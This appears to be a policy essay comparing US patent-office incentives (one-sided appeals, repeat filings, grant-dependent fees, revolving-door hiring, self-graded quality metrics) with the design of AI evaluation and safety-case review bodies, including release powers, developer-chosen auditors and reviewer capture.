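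Wasserman (2011) argued in *The PTO's Asymmetric Incentives* that a patent office wanting to avoid scrutiny and reversal by the court will lean towards granting patents, so that the court is likely to uphold most of its refusals. Masur's *Patent Inflation* developed a similar argument into a model, which assumes that the office's leaders look after its interests, that judges disagree about what deserves a patent, and that only refused applicants can appeal.

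The disagreement among judges matters because the court usually decides cases in panels of three. Suppose only four of twelve judges would allow a certain kind of patent. A randomly drawn panel would have a majority in favour about 24 percent of the time. An office that wants to avoid losing in court might therefore grant a patent that two-thirds of the judges consider invalid.

Masur also expects the law to loosen over time. The law normally stays the same when the court upholds a refusal, but if a generous panel overturns one, its ruling becomes a precedent, and the office has to grant still more patents to keep the same safety margin. The court had overturned only about 12 percent of the office's decisions since 1997, which Masur compares with about 20 percent for civil appeals in general.

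Ouellette accepts that the office errs towards granting patents but doubts that one-sided appeals have loosened the law. She read all 324 rulings on patentability that the court published in five selected years, and only 25 overturned or set aside a decision by the office against a patent. Later cases cited those 25 significantly less often than the others. An older court also heard only appeals from refusals, yet most of the complaints about looser law came after Congress replaced it in 1982.

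In *Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?*, Rai (2011) questions whether the patent office fears the court that much. The office lost a case about gene patents in 1993, pressed its position again and lost again in 1995. It also lost two similar software cases, in 1989 and 1994. Rai suggests that the office sometimes has reasons to be strict, for instance because a generous ruling can bring in many dubious applications.

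Masur's reply, *Inflation Indicators*, attributes the small number of reversals to the office avoiding cases it might lose. All the older court's judges heard each case together, so an applicant couldn't benefit from drawing a favourable panel. Masur attributes the repeated defeats to the ordinary inconsistency of a huge organisation, which was already granting many gene and software patents.

These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, because a low number of reversals counts as support and repeated reversals count as noise. Masur does offer a proper test. If the theory is right, the rules on what deserves a patent should have loosened more than the rules that come up only in infringement suits. Nobody in this exchange ran that test, so the claim about the law remains unproven.

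The simpler claim, that one-sided appeals make refusals more burdensome, has much wider support. It is less clear how much these appeals affect an individual examiner. The office received about half a million applications in 2010, and only about one appeal reached the tribunal for every 40 applications. Time pressure probably matters more in daily work.

Rai also describes a case in which outsiders made the patent office stricter. In the 1990s the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, worried that patents on gene fragments of unknown function would obstruct research. The patent office resisted at first, but the agency was respected and had an interest in seeing such patents refused, and it kept pressing. The office issued stricter guidelines in 2001, and the court upheld them in 2005.

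### Applicants who come back

The US patent office can never permanently refuse an application. An applicant can request continued examination, which reopens the same application, or file a continuing application, which is a new application based on the old one. Applicants can do either as many times as they like.

Suppose a bad application has a 20 percent chance of being granted each time an examiner considers it. If the rounds were independent, its chance of being granted would be 49 percent after three rounds and 67 percent after five. In practice the rounds are not independent, because the same examiner often handles several of them. Applicants may also narrow their claims between rounds, so some of the later grants are correct. But the examiner can end the series only by granting a patent. Otherwise it continues until the applicant gives up.

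Frakes and Wasserman report in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* that repeat filings of both kinds rose from 11 percent of applications in fiscal 1980 to 40 percent in fiscal 2012. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that continuing applications rose from about 127,000 in fiscal 2017 to 156,000 in fiscal 2023, or almost 24 percent of the total, while total filings stayed at about 650,000 a year. The newer figure leaves out requests for continued examination, so it doesn't show that repeat filing has declined since 2012. Not every continuing application follows a refusal, since a company can accept a patent on some claims and keep pursuing others.

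Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the patent office grants patents to stop applicants from refiling. They expected it to do so only when it couldn't keep up with its work, and mainly in fields where applicants tend to refile. A refused software company is more likely to refile than a refused furniture maker, so granting the software patent saves the office more future work.

They obtained data on all 4,733,263 applications filed between 1991 and 2010 and divided them into 37 technology groups. They ranked the groups by how common repeat filings were at the start of the period. Software, business methods, medical devices and genetics ranked high, and furniture, house fixtures and clothing ranked low. For each year they also calculated a score for how well the office's income from existing patents could cover the examinations waiting in its queue. The basic comparison is

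effect = change in grant rate where refiling is common − change in grant rate where it is rare

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences all fields alike, such as a stricter director. The actual analysis uses the whole range of refiling rates, and the results below compare fields whose rates are two standard deviations apart.

In the early 1990s the patent office's finances improved, and the difference in grant rates between fields with many repeat filings and other fields hardly changed. Between 1994 and 1995 the office's financial score fell by about 23 percent, and the difference grew by roughly 11 percentage points. By 2008, when the office's finances were at their worst, the difference had grown by about 16 points. Patents in fields with many repeat filings had also gained about 1.3 more claims than those in other fields by 2006.

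Several other results fit the explanation. Repeat filings became less common in the high-refiling fields relative to the others, as expected if early grants kept applicants from returning. The effect was stronger for large companies, which refile more often than small ones. It hardly changed when Frakes and Wasserman left out the fields affected by court rulings that had made software and business methods easier to patent.

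The timing is less convincing. About two-thirds of the change came in a single year, although the office's condition kept getting worse for more than a decade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office quickly reached the limit of what it was willing to do, but a one-off event in 1995 that favoured the same fields would have produced much the same pattern. A trade agreement changed how long patents last around then, but the result held when they accounted for this.

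The 16 points also don't mean 16 wrongful patents per 100 software applications. The comparison can't distinguish more grants in software from fewer in furniture. Frakes and Wasserman presume that most of the additional patents were marginal, but had no direct measure of whether they were bad. They also acknowledge that their design cannot fully prove the cause.

It is also unclear how thousands of examiners would come to act on the office's wish for fewer repeat filings. One former supervisor told Frakes and Wasserman that a strained office would grant patents faster and that the pressure would come from the top. In a 2013 email, the office's training department asked for courses to "help reduce RCE filings" (requests for continued examination). The slides encouraged examiners to identify patentable material early. Frakes and Wasserman recognise that this may be good advice, since it saves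 everyone time when part of an invention deserves a patent. But managers can see a long queue more easily than a wrongful grant, so advice to finish sooner could lead to more grants even if nobody asked for bad ones.

In 2007 the office tried to limit repeat filings. A court blocked the rule just before it took effect, and the office withdrew it in 2009. In The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman proposed allowing only one repeat filing. They acknowledged that repeat filings can be useful in fields such as biotechnology, where applicants refine their claims over time, and that Congress might have to authorise the limit.

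An AI evaluation body shouldn't copy this limit. A developer who gets a bad review ought to fix the model or the argument and come back, and the second version may be safer. But reviewers may get tired of repeating the same objection, so the body could keep each objection open until someone writes down why the new evidence answers it. It also shouldn't judge reviewers by how quickly they close cases.

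### Whether examiners recognise weak applications

Making refusals easier helps only if examiners can tell which applications are weak. If they can't, the office needs examiners who know more or have more time. Lei and Wright (2009) tested this in *Why Weak Patents?*.

They took US patents with filing dates between 1990 and 1995 whose owners had also applied in Europe, and used the European outcome as a sign of how strong each patent was. A language-processing program then looked for earlier patents with similar text that the US patent did not cite. From these they calculated

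share missed = similar patents not cited ÷ (similar patents not cited + patents cited)

The share missed is 25 percent for a patent that cites nine earlier patents and misses three, and 50 percent for one that cites six and misses six.

If examiners can't tell good applications from bad ones, they should search about equally long for each. Missing a high share of the relevant documents is then bad luck, and the patent is more likely to be weak because one of those documents might have ruled it out. If examiners can tell, they should search briefly when an application looks good and much harder when it looks bad, since they need proof to refuse it. The patents with a high share of missed documents should then be the strong ones.

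Lei and Wright found the second pattern. Patents with a higher share missed did better in Europe, even among patents with the same examiner, technology and application year. Almost 35 percent of the patents in the sample had failed in Europe. Lei and Wright's explanation is that an examiner often suspects that an application is weak, searches hard and tries to reject it, but the applicant persists until the examiner gives in. The later journal version, *Why weak patents?*, compared the texts using latent semantic analysis and also found that examiners tend to search harder on weaker patents.

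But the share missed is an indirect measure of effort. A weak application may closely resemble earlier documents that are easy to find, so a low share could mean an easy search rather than a long one. Lei and Wright tested several other explanations and found them unpersuasive, but similar wording doesn't prove that a document was relevant. Their sample also contains only granted patents, so it can't show how many weak applications examiners recognised and successfully refused.

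Lei and Wright concluded that a lack of resources did not cause weak patents at the margin, and that the office could do much about them without hiring anyone, by giving examiners more power to refuse. They are probably right that examiners often recognise weak applications, but they go too far in dismissing resources. An examiner may suspect within an hour that the lighted fishing lure is obvious, but need another fifteen hours to prove it by finding the two older documents and explaining why a designer would have combined them. Individual examiners also grant more patents when a promotion cuts their hours, which is better evidence on the effect of resources because it follows examiners whose hours actually changed.

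For staffing, it helps to separate the two steps:

share of bad files stopped = share recognised × share of recognised files refused

Suppose reviewers recognise 75 percent of bad files but refuse only a third of those they recognise, and so stop 25 percent of all bad files. If the body hires better experts and recognition rises to 90 percent, it stops 30 percent. If it keeps the same staff but makes refusals easier, so that reviewers refuse two-thirds of the bad files they recognise, it stops 50 percent. With different starting figures, hiring could easily be the better choice.

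An AI evaluation body can find out more directly than Lei and Wright could whether its reviewers miss inadequate safety cases or pass them despite having doubts. Before the final decision, each reviewer could privately record how likely they think the safety case is to be inadequate. If cases that most reviewers distrust keep passing, hiring more reviewers like them won't help much. If later problems turn up mostly in cases that nobody distrusted, the body needs more expertise or more time.

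### Who can stop an AI release

A safety case seems to avoid much of this trouble, because the developer has to show that the system is safe, and an unconvinced reviewer doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. But this helps only if the model stays off the market when the reviewer isn't convinced. At the end of 2026, none of the main rules in the EU, California, New York or US federal practice makes a developer wait for government approval.

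| Rules | Who decides on release | What public authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | Demand information and safety measures, restrict or recall a model, impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Seek penalties for missing or false disclosures, or for breaking the developer's own safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | Seek penalties for similar failures |
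| US federal testing framework | The developer | Test models with the developer's consent and give advice |

The EU comes closest to having a power to refuse. Under its Code of Practice, the developer proposes the criteria for acceptable risk, judges whether the model meets them, and commits not to release it if it doesn't. The AI Office can use its enforcement powers if it disagrees, but before it can request measures against a risk, its own evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". So the developer has to convince only itself before releasing a model, and the office must then build a case against the model, much as a patent examiner must build one against an application.

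Developers can also appeal more easily than outsiders can. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Outsiders have no comparably simple way to challenge a decision not to act. The Act does give them some influence, because the panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The panel could do for AI what the National Institutes of Health did for gene patents, if its members are willing to keep pressing the AI Office.

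California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Nobody in the state government has to read the report before the release, and the law gives no one the power to stop the release.

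New York came closer to a ban. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Even the original version would have let the developer judge the risk first, and the state would have had to go to court to show that the developer was wrong.

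The federal testing framework can delay a release by up to 30 days, but only if the developer takes part. Even a finding that a model is very dangerous would not be a legal refusal, because the government rules only on whether the framework covers the model.

### A power to block training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation he outlined would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

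A fixed wait applies whether or not anyone objects, so a reviewer doesn't have to win an argument to get it. Blocking a training run requires a decision, and how hard that decision is to defend depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the government has to show that the run is dangerous, its reviewers will be in the position of patent examiners, with far more money at stake. A company would have reason to sue only if it were blocked. If the developer has to show that the run is safe enough, a reviewer can refuse because the evidence is missing, which is much easier to defend.

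David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that companies bend regulation to their advantage, for example through rules that large firms can afford and smaller competitors can't. This is a fair worry about a proposal from the head of a leading AI company, especially since evaluators inside the companies could come to share their hosts' views.

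But capture can also make a regulator too lenient towards the companies it oversees, and this can happen even to a body with no power to refuse. The objection is a better argument for designing the power carefully than for withholding it. The law could, for instance, exempt small developers and let outsiders challenge permissions as well as refusals.

### When a reviewer can only advise

An advisory body doesn't issue refusals, so it has none to defend on appeal, but its reviewers can still have reasons not to object. AISI could lose access to the next model after a harsh report, because that access depends on the developer's goodwill. A reviewer who objects also has to explain the objection to colleagues and to the company, possibly a few days before a launch.

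Deference is therefore harder to detect in AI evaluation than in patent examination, where researchers can at least count grants. Reviewers might soften a serious objection into a "suggestion for future work" between the first draft and the last. They might accept the developer's risk threshold without asking whether it is reasonable, or report only on the tests they finished and leave out the ones the company didn't allow. Each choice can be defensible, and outsiders may never learn that reviewers made it.

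Some advisory reviewers resist pressure, as METR's harsh review of Anthropic's misalignment argument shows. But a reviewer with a public reputation for independence has more to lose from a lenient report than a civil servant whose advice stays confidential.

An advisory body can make it easier for reviewers to object without new legal powers. It could give every safety case one of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, the evidence contradicts the claim, or the developer has not shown that the claim is true. The third would apply automatically when time runs out or the developer withholds something the reviewers need. Reviewers would then have to justify a favourable verdict, but could withhold one without proving danger.

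The body would have to publish the verdict, or at least send it to a minister who has to respond, because a company can easily ignore a private "not shown". It should also agree on this procedure with developers before it sees their models. A developer about to receive a bad verdict has a reason to object to the rules, and a body that depends on their goodwill would find it hard to insist on the rules then.

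## Funding and future employers

Reviewers may also go easy on an applicant because their office needs the applicant's money, or because they hope to work for the applicant one day. Economists have found signs of both at the US patent office.

### Fees that depend on a grant

Before 1991, fees covered about half of the patent office's costs. Congress then raised them by roughly 70 percent and left the office to fund itself almost entirely from user fees. But the fee for an examination covers only part of its cost. Frakes and Wasserman (2013) report in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* that an average examination cost about $3,600 in fiscal 2011. The last two rows of the table are derived from their figures.

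| Fiscal 2011 | Large company | Small applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Examination fee | $1,090 | $545 |
| Issue fee, due on grant | $1,510 | $755 |
| Three renewal fees, due over 11.5 years | $7,570 | $3,785 |
| Office's balance if it refuses | −$2,510 | −$3,055 |
| Office's balance if it grants and the owner always renews | +$6,570 | +$1,485 |

By fiscal 2016, a large company paid $1,600 for an examination that cost the patent office about $4,200, according to The Hamilton Project, so the office still lost money on every application it refused.

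There are good reasons to doubt that this affects decisions. Officials may not care about the size of their budget, and Congress has never let the patent office spend its fees freely. Examiners also work fairly independently, so an order to grant more patents might have little effect. But examiners can feel a budget shortage without any order, because overtime is likely to be among the first things cut.

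### Which applications gained after 1991

If fee income influences the patent office's decisions, the effect should be largest where granting a patent brings in the most. Owners paid the first renewal fee on about 94 percent of semiconductor patents but only about 62 percent of patents on amusement devices. The office could raise about $6,800 more by granting one more patent in a field where owners pay 90 percent of renewal fees, or nine more in a field where they pay 10 percent. Large companies also pay twice as much as small applicants.

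Frakes and Wasserman used annual figures on applications and grants from 1983 to 2010. They compared how grant rates changed after 1991 in fields with high and low renewal rates, and for large and small applicants. As in their study of repeat filings, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of anything that affects all applications alike.

After the reform, a field's grant rate gained about 5.9 percentage points relative to that of a field with a renewal rate 10 points lower. Large companies' grant rate gained 6.4 points relative to that of small applicants. Both estimates have a margin of error of three to four points. There was no trend in this direction before 1991. The results also held when fields where courts had made patents easier to get were excluded. Large companies had not become more selective about what they filed.

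Frakes and Wasserman found that the patent office favoured profitable applications more when it was short of money. This suggests that officials wanted to keep the office running, because an office that wanted a bigger budget would favour those applications all the time. Until 2003, Congress diverted part of the fees to other programmes, which made granting more patents less rewarding. Large companies had an advantage of about 3 points in those years and about 12 points afterwards.

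These two explanations are hard to separate because the years after 2003 were also the years when the office's finances were weak. In a model that included both, the office's finances no longer had a clear effect on the high-renewal fields, but they still had a clear effect on large companies.

The gaps also opened several years after the reform. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office was under no pressure at first because it had just begun to collect the large twelve-year renewal fees. But grant rates in fields with many repeat filings rose in the mid-1990s too, and large companies both refile more and pay more. The fee study takes requests for continued examination into account, but the two studies may still partly measure the same change, so adding their effects together could count it twice. Neither study directly shows that the extra patents were bad.

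Congress gave small applicants a fee discount to help them. If Frakes and Wasserman are right, the discount also gives the patent office a reason to favor their larger competitors.

### Charging the same for either answer

By the time an examiner decides, the office has already paid for the examination. What it stands to gain is therefore

gain from granting = issue fee + renewal fees the owner is likely to pay

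Frakes and Wasserman propose removing nearly all of the patent office's financial gain from granting patents. According to The Hamilton Project's summary of the plan, examination fees would rise to cover the cost of examination, and issue fees would disappear. Renewal fees would remain, because they encourage owners to give up patents they no longer value, but the money would go into a separate fund that pays rebates to small applicants.

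Higher examination fees could deter some good applications, but the brief cites evidence that doubling or tripling them would not seriously restrict access, and an increase from $1,600 to $4,200 is within that range. Grants would still be linked to money, because a fuller rebate fund would make the office's finances easier to manage, but the link would be far weaker than it is now.

AI evaluation bodies today don't earn money from favourable verdicts. AISI belongs to a ministry, the American centre to a federal agency and the AI Office to the European Commission, and all three depend on public budgets. They do, however, also depend on politicians who may want AI companies to invest in their country.

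If a government later asks developers to pay for reviews, it should collect the fee when they submit the safety case and keep it whatever the verdict. A levy on income from released models would work like a patent renewal fee, because the evaluation body would lose money whenever it kept a model off the market. A fixed annual charge for every large developer would avoid this.

### Access as a form of payment

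AISI does need access to developers' models, and it could lose that access after a harsh report. The patent evidence suggests that good motives don't protect a body from this kind of pressure. Patent office officials seem to have bent their decisions to keep examinations going. An AISI manager might likewise soften a report because losing access would leave the public worse off. That could be the right choice in a single case, but if a body does it every time, it keeps its access and the public learns little from its reports.

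An AI evaluation body also depends on fewer developers for access than the patent office does on applicants for fees. The patent office has many thousands of applicants, and few of them could hurt it by leaving. If an evaluation body covers 5 to 15 developers, it loses 7 to 20 percent of them when one withdraws, and it may lose access to the most capable models.

A legal right of access would solve most of this. Without one, a body could ask developers to sign agreements that cover several future models, so that one harsh report doesn't put the next test at risk. It could also publish what access it requested and what it received. Its staff who negotiate access shouldn't edit the findings.

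### Examiners who join the firms they reviewed

Many patent examiners leave after a few years to become patent agents or attorneys, usually for much higher pay. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied these moves in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*.

Only licensed practitioners may represent inventors before the patent office, which publishes a list of them with their employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann used archived copies of the list from 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015 and matched the names to the examiners of about a million applications decided between 2001 and 2016. They checked a random 5 percent of examiners against online sources and found the list nearly complete. An examiner who left the office in 2003 and changed jobs before 2009 might appear under the wrong employer, but such errors would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

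Nearly all the new employers were law firms, not the companies whose inventions the examiners had judged. The cover sheet of each letter from the patent office prominently shows the law firm's name and address, but may not name the inventor's company. Examiners who later became practitioners handled about 7 percent of the applications.

These examiners granted 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more of the applications from the firm that later hired them. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's general success. Tabakovic and Wollmann also checked whether the leniency extended to other possible employers by looking at firms near the one that did the hiring, since people choose jobs largely by location. The examiners granted about 5 points more of the applications from firms in the same postcode area and about 2 points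 more from firms elsewhere in the same city, although none of these firms had hired them.

The estimate for the actual employers rests on few cases. When Tabakovic and Wollmann removed those employers' applications to study the neighbouring firms, their sample shrank by only about 170 out of a million. An increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points on 170 applications is 14 to 20 extra patents, so the whole practice accounts for a tiny part of the office's wrongful approvals. Chance would not easily produce an increase this large, but the true figure for the strictest comparison could be from about 3 to 14 points.

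### Capture or familiarity

An examiner might appear to favour a firm for innocent reasons. Suppose a firm happens to send an examiner several excellent applications. The examiner grants them, comes to admire the firm and later applies for a job there. The data would suggest leniency towards a future employer even though every decision was correct.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways. One test used the job market, which should affect the value of pleasing a possible employer but not admiration. In years when private employment grew strongly, the extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. These averages come from 170 applications over some 15 years, or about eleven a year. The version based on firms' locations uses more cases and shows a clearer relationship, so it deserves more weight.

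The next test used the examiners' universities, which they had chosen before they reviewed any applications. Examiners tend to find their next job near where they studied, and those who left for a law firm had granted more patents to firms near their old university. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. This makes loyalty to a home region an unlikely explanation, unless those who leave feel it most.

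The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also look weaker. They received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, whereas they should have received more if the applications had been excellent. Examination normally adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, and longer claims are usually narrower. For future employers, it added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words, although the claims data contain errors that nobody could fully correct.

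This test relies on citations, which are a questionable measure of whether an office should have granted a patent. Cockburn and colleagues found that courts more often struck down patents granted by examiners whose patents attract many citations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if citations were a good measure. The tests based on hiring and location don't depend on citations, and they are fairly good evidence that hopes of a job influence some decisions.

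Prospective employers can influence an examiner without a deal, because the examiner may avoid annoying people who could soon consider them for a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that this makes the revolving door harder to police than bribery. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but a firm and an official can both follow the customs of their industry without discussing them.

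### Whether reviewers of AI have the same temptation

The conditions behind the patent result are present in AI evaluation. Reviewers know whose model they are judging, they have a good deal of discretion, and the developers are obvious future employers. A reviewer who offends one of five leading developers may lose a fifth of the best jobs in the field, whereas a patent examiner who offends one law firm can still apply to hundreds of others.

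The effect could be smaller in AI evaluation because a team would normally review a safety case. Patent examiners mostly decide alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval as largely a rubber stamp. But a team offers little protection if all its members hope to work for the same company.

Developers may also want to hire people who are good at finding faults. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research on the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that law firms that defend companies hired the harsher prosecutors. Studies of bank examiners have also tended not to find regulatory capture, and *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) concludes that the effects differ between agencies. An AI evaluator who breaks through a model's safeguards has shown a skill that developers pay for. Career hopes could therefore encourage evaluators to test thoroughly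 but still discourage them from concluding that a company shouldn't release its model.

People already move in both directions between AI companies and evaluation bodies. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American centre's predecessor in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at AISI. These moves show that a reviewer can reasonably expect a career that includes both kinds of employer, though they are not evidence that anyone's judgement was biased.

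### Conflict rules and the case for movement

General rules for public servants cover part of the problem. US law bars federal employees from working on a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with. After they leave, they may not represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled. British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after leaving. EU officials must report a new job during the same period, and their institution can forbid it or attach conditions. The EU's AI Act also requires the experts on the AI Office's panel to be independent of AI providers.

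The American rule on job negotiations starts too late to prevent the leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann measured, because it doesn't cover a reviewer who hopes for a job but hasn't mentioned it to anyone. The examiners were lenient towards nearby firms that never hired them and perhaps never spoke to them about a job.

A long ban on working for developers would address the incentive to favor future employers, but it would make recruitment much harder. Developers employ most of the people who know how advanced models are trained and how they fail, and many of those people would refuse a government job that shut them out of their field afterwards. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as support for bans, partly because the prospect of a better job may attract able people and make them work harder. When not dealing with future employers, examiners who later left for law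 firms granted patents that received roughly 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents.

A body loses far fewer reviewers by excusing individuals from particular cases than by refusing to hire from developers. Suppose a body has 30 reviewers and 10 of them came from developers, two from each of five companies. If nobody reviews a former employer, each company's safety cases lose two possible reviewers. A ban on hiring from developers would remove all ten from every case. Excusal works badly when most of the recruits come from one company, because its safety cases then lose the reviewers who know its systems best. A body should therefore monitor how many of its recruits come from each company. It also needs a rule on shares, since a recruit may still own part of a former employer.

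A short paid wait seems reasonable for reviewers who leave to join a company they recently reviewed. If five of the 30 reviewers left for such companies each year, a full-year wait would add about a sixth to the payroll, so three or six months may be more realistic. A colleague who has no plans to leave could also reread the departing reviewer's recent work on the new employer. This would catch some leniency and might discourage it.

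A still cheaper option is to require disclosure, as the SEC does. Its former staff must file a notice before they represent a company to the agency. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cites a count of 789 notices in five years, some from people who had left only days earlier. Notices like these let outsiders see which companies hire from which teams, though they don't stop anyone from moving.

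### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The newest American arrangement gives the reviewed company more influence than fees or careers do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of checks, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors, whose reports the boards would review independently (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

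Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a set of dates in December. Each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December, and by then should also have an internal safety team and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

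Each company therefore has to choose its auditor at least a month before the deadline for its own minimum standards. If the auditor then checks the company against those standards, the company will have chosen both the auditor and the standards.

Patent examiners differ greatly, but near-random assignment protects the public because applicants can't choose their examiner. A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose four audit firms are available and each has a 30 percent chance of accepting a doubtful safety case. If their judgements are independent, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one would accept it. The company can find out which firm is likely to agree with it through preliminary talks, without bribing anyone. The auditor also has a reason to be lenient, because it will want the contract again next year.

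Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. An independent board committee would help if it chose the auditor and received the full report directly, because the managers who want to launch a model would have less control over the audit. The committee's members would still owe their first duty to the company.

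Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging a safety case, so the repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI evaluation.

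Assignment and payment would be easier to copy. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version could let companies keep paying for the audits while a government body picked the auditor from an approved list and set the fee. Until then, an AI evaluation body should treat a company-paid audit as part of the developer's own evidence. The audit can save reviewers some work, but they should ask how the company chose the auditor, what the contract left out and whether another auditor had already turned the job down.

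## How a review body measures its own quality

Like a company that picks its own auditor, a government office that grades its own work has an interest in a good result. The US patent office grades its own work in two ways. Supervisors review some of each examiner's office actions and use the results in the examiner's performance rating. A separate quality assurance unit rechecks about 12,000 randomly selected office actions a year, roughly 1 percent, and the office reports the results to Congress. In 2025 GAO and the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General audited these checks and found flaws that tend to make examination look better than it is.

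### Wrong every time and still passing

The strangest flaw is in the formula for an examiner's error rate:

error rate = reviewed office actions with a clear error ÷ all office actions the examiner issued that year

Until fiscal 2026, supervisors had to review at least two office actions per examiner each quarter, or eight a year. An average examiner issues about 140. If all eight reviewed actions contain a clear error, the examiner's error rate is 8 ÷ 140, or 5.7 percent, which is still within the 6.49 percent limit for a "fully successful" rating. An examiner needs ten errors to exceed the limit, because nine give only 6.43 percent. GAO found that fewer than 20 percent of examiners had ten or more reviews in any year from fiscal 2021 to 2023.

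The formula treats every action as correct unless the supervisor found an error in it, including the 132 that the supervisor never reviewed. It also favours fast examiners. An examiner who issues 120 actions and has eight errors scores 6.7 percent and fails, while one who issues 160 and has eight errors scores 5 percent and passes.

The USPTO says it raised the minimum to four in-depth reviews a quarter, or 16 a year, for fiscal 2026. The table shows how this affects an examiner who issues 140 actions.

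| | 8 reviews a year | 16 reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if every reviewed action has a clear error | 5.7% (passes) | 11.4% (fails) |
| Most errors an examiner can have and still pass | 8 of 8 | 9 of 16 |
| Error rate if a quarter of the reviewed actions have a clear error | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The right-hand column assumes that the formula and the limit still apply. The office's presentation of the new plan gives neither, so they may have changed. If they haven't, an examiner can still pass despite being wrong in more than half of the reviewed actions.

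Supervisors also have a lot of freedom in what they review and what they count. They don't have to choose office actions at random, and one examiner told GAO that they were allowed to pick the actions for review and took extra care with those. An action with five errors counts as one error. Supervisors can also leave an error out of the rating and coach the examiner instead, which officials said they usually do the first time or two. This is a sensible way to teach, because people hide mistakes less when they aren't penalized for them. But the office uses the same reviews to measure quality, so its figures leave out the errors that supervisors forgave.

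In fiscal 2023 about 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings. Commerce Department guidance describes the higher of these as "rare, high-quality performance".

The office replied that since fiscal 2021 it had taken action against more than 500 examiners for unacceptable quality, and that more than 400 of them had left. The examiners it acted against may be mostly junior, since supervisors review all of a junior examiner's office actions and can easily find more than nine errors. The arithmetic above is mainly a problem with senior examiners, who sign their own decisions.

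Dividing by the number of reviewed actions would fix the formula, but eight reviews would still be too few. An examiner who gets a quarter of all actions wrong has a 37 percent chance of showing at most one error in eight random reviews. The chance of at most two errors in sixteen is 20 percent, so the extra reviews help if supervisors choose the actions at random.

### Good scores on the parts and a worse total

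The quality assurance unit's sample is random and much larger. In fiscal 2023 it found that 98.2 percent of office actions correctly applied the rules on what kinds of invention can have a patent, 96.0 percent those on novelty, 92.2 percent those on obviousness and 94.4 percent those on clear disclosure. An office action is right only if it gets all four right, and if the errors were independent, the share would be

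0.982 × 0.960 × 0.922 × 0.944 = 0.82

About 84 percent of office actions met all four requirements. The four error rates add up to 19 percent, so 81 percent of actions would have been right if none had more than one kind of error. The actual share was higher because some actions had several kinds, but the difference is small, so most of the faulty actions failed on a single requirement.

The unit checks rejections as well as grants and counts wrongful rejections as errors, so this 84 percent isn't quite the share of granted patents that are valid, although GAO sometimes describes it that way. The standard is also strict, because one wrongly judged claim makes the whole office action non-compliant.

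The patent office publishes the overall figure in a spreadsheet on its website but has targets only for the four parts. It told GAO that it had used a combined quality score from 2011 to 2015, and that applicants found the score hid what was driving quality. GAO replied that it was instead asking for a target for the share of office actions that comply with every requirement at once. GAO's request seems right because applicants and competitors care whether the whole decision is correct, although separate figures do help managers decide what to teach. The office eventually agreed to the request.

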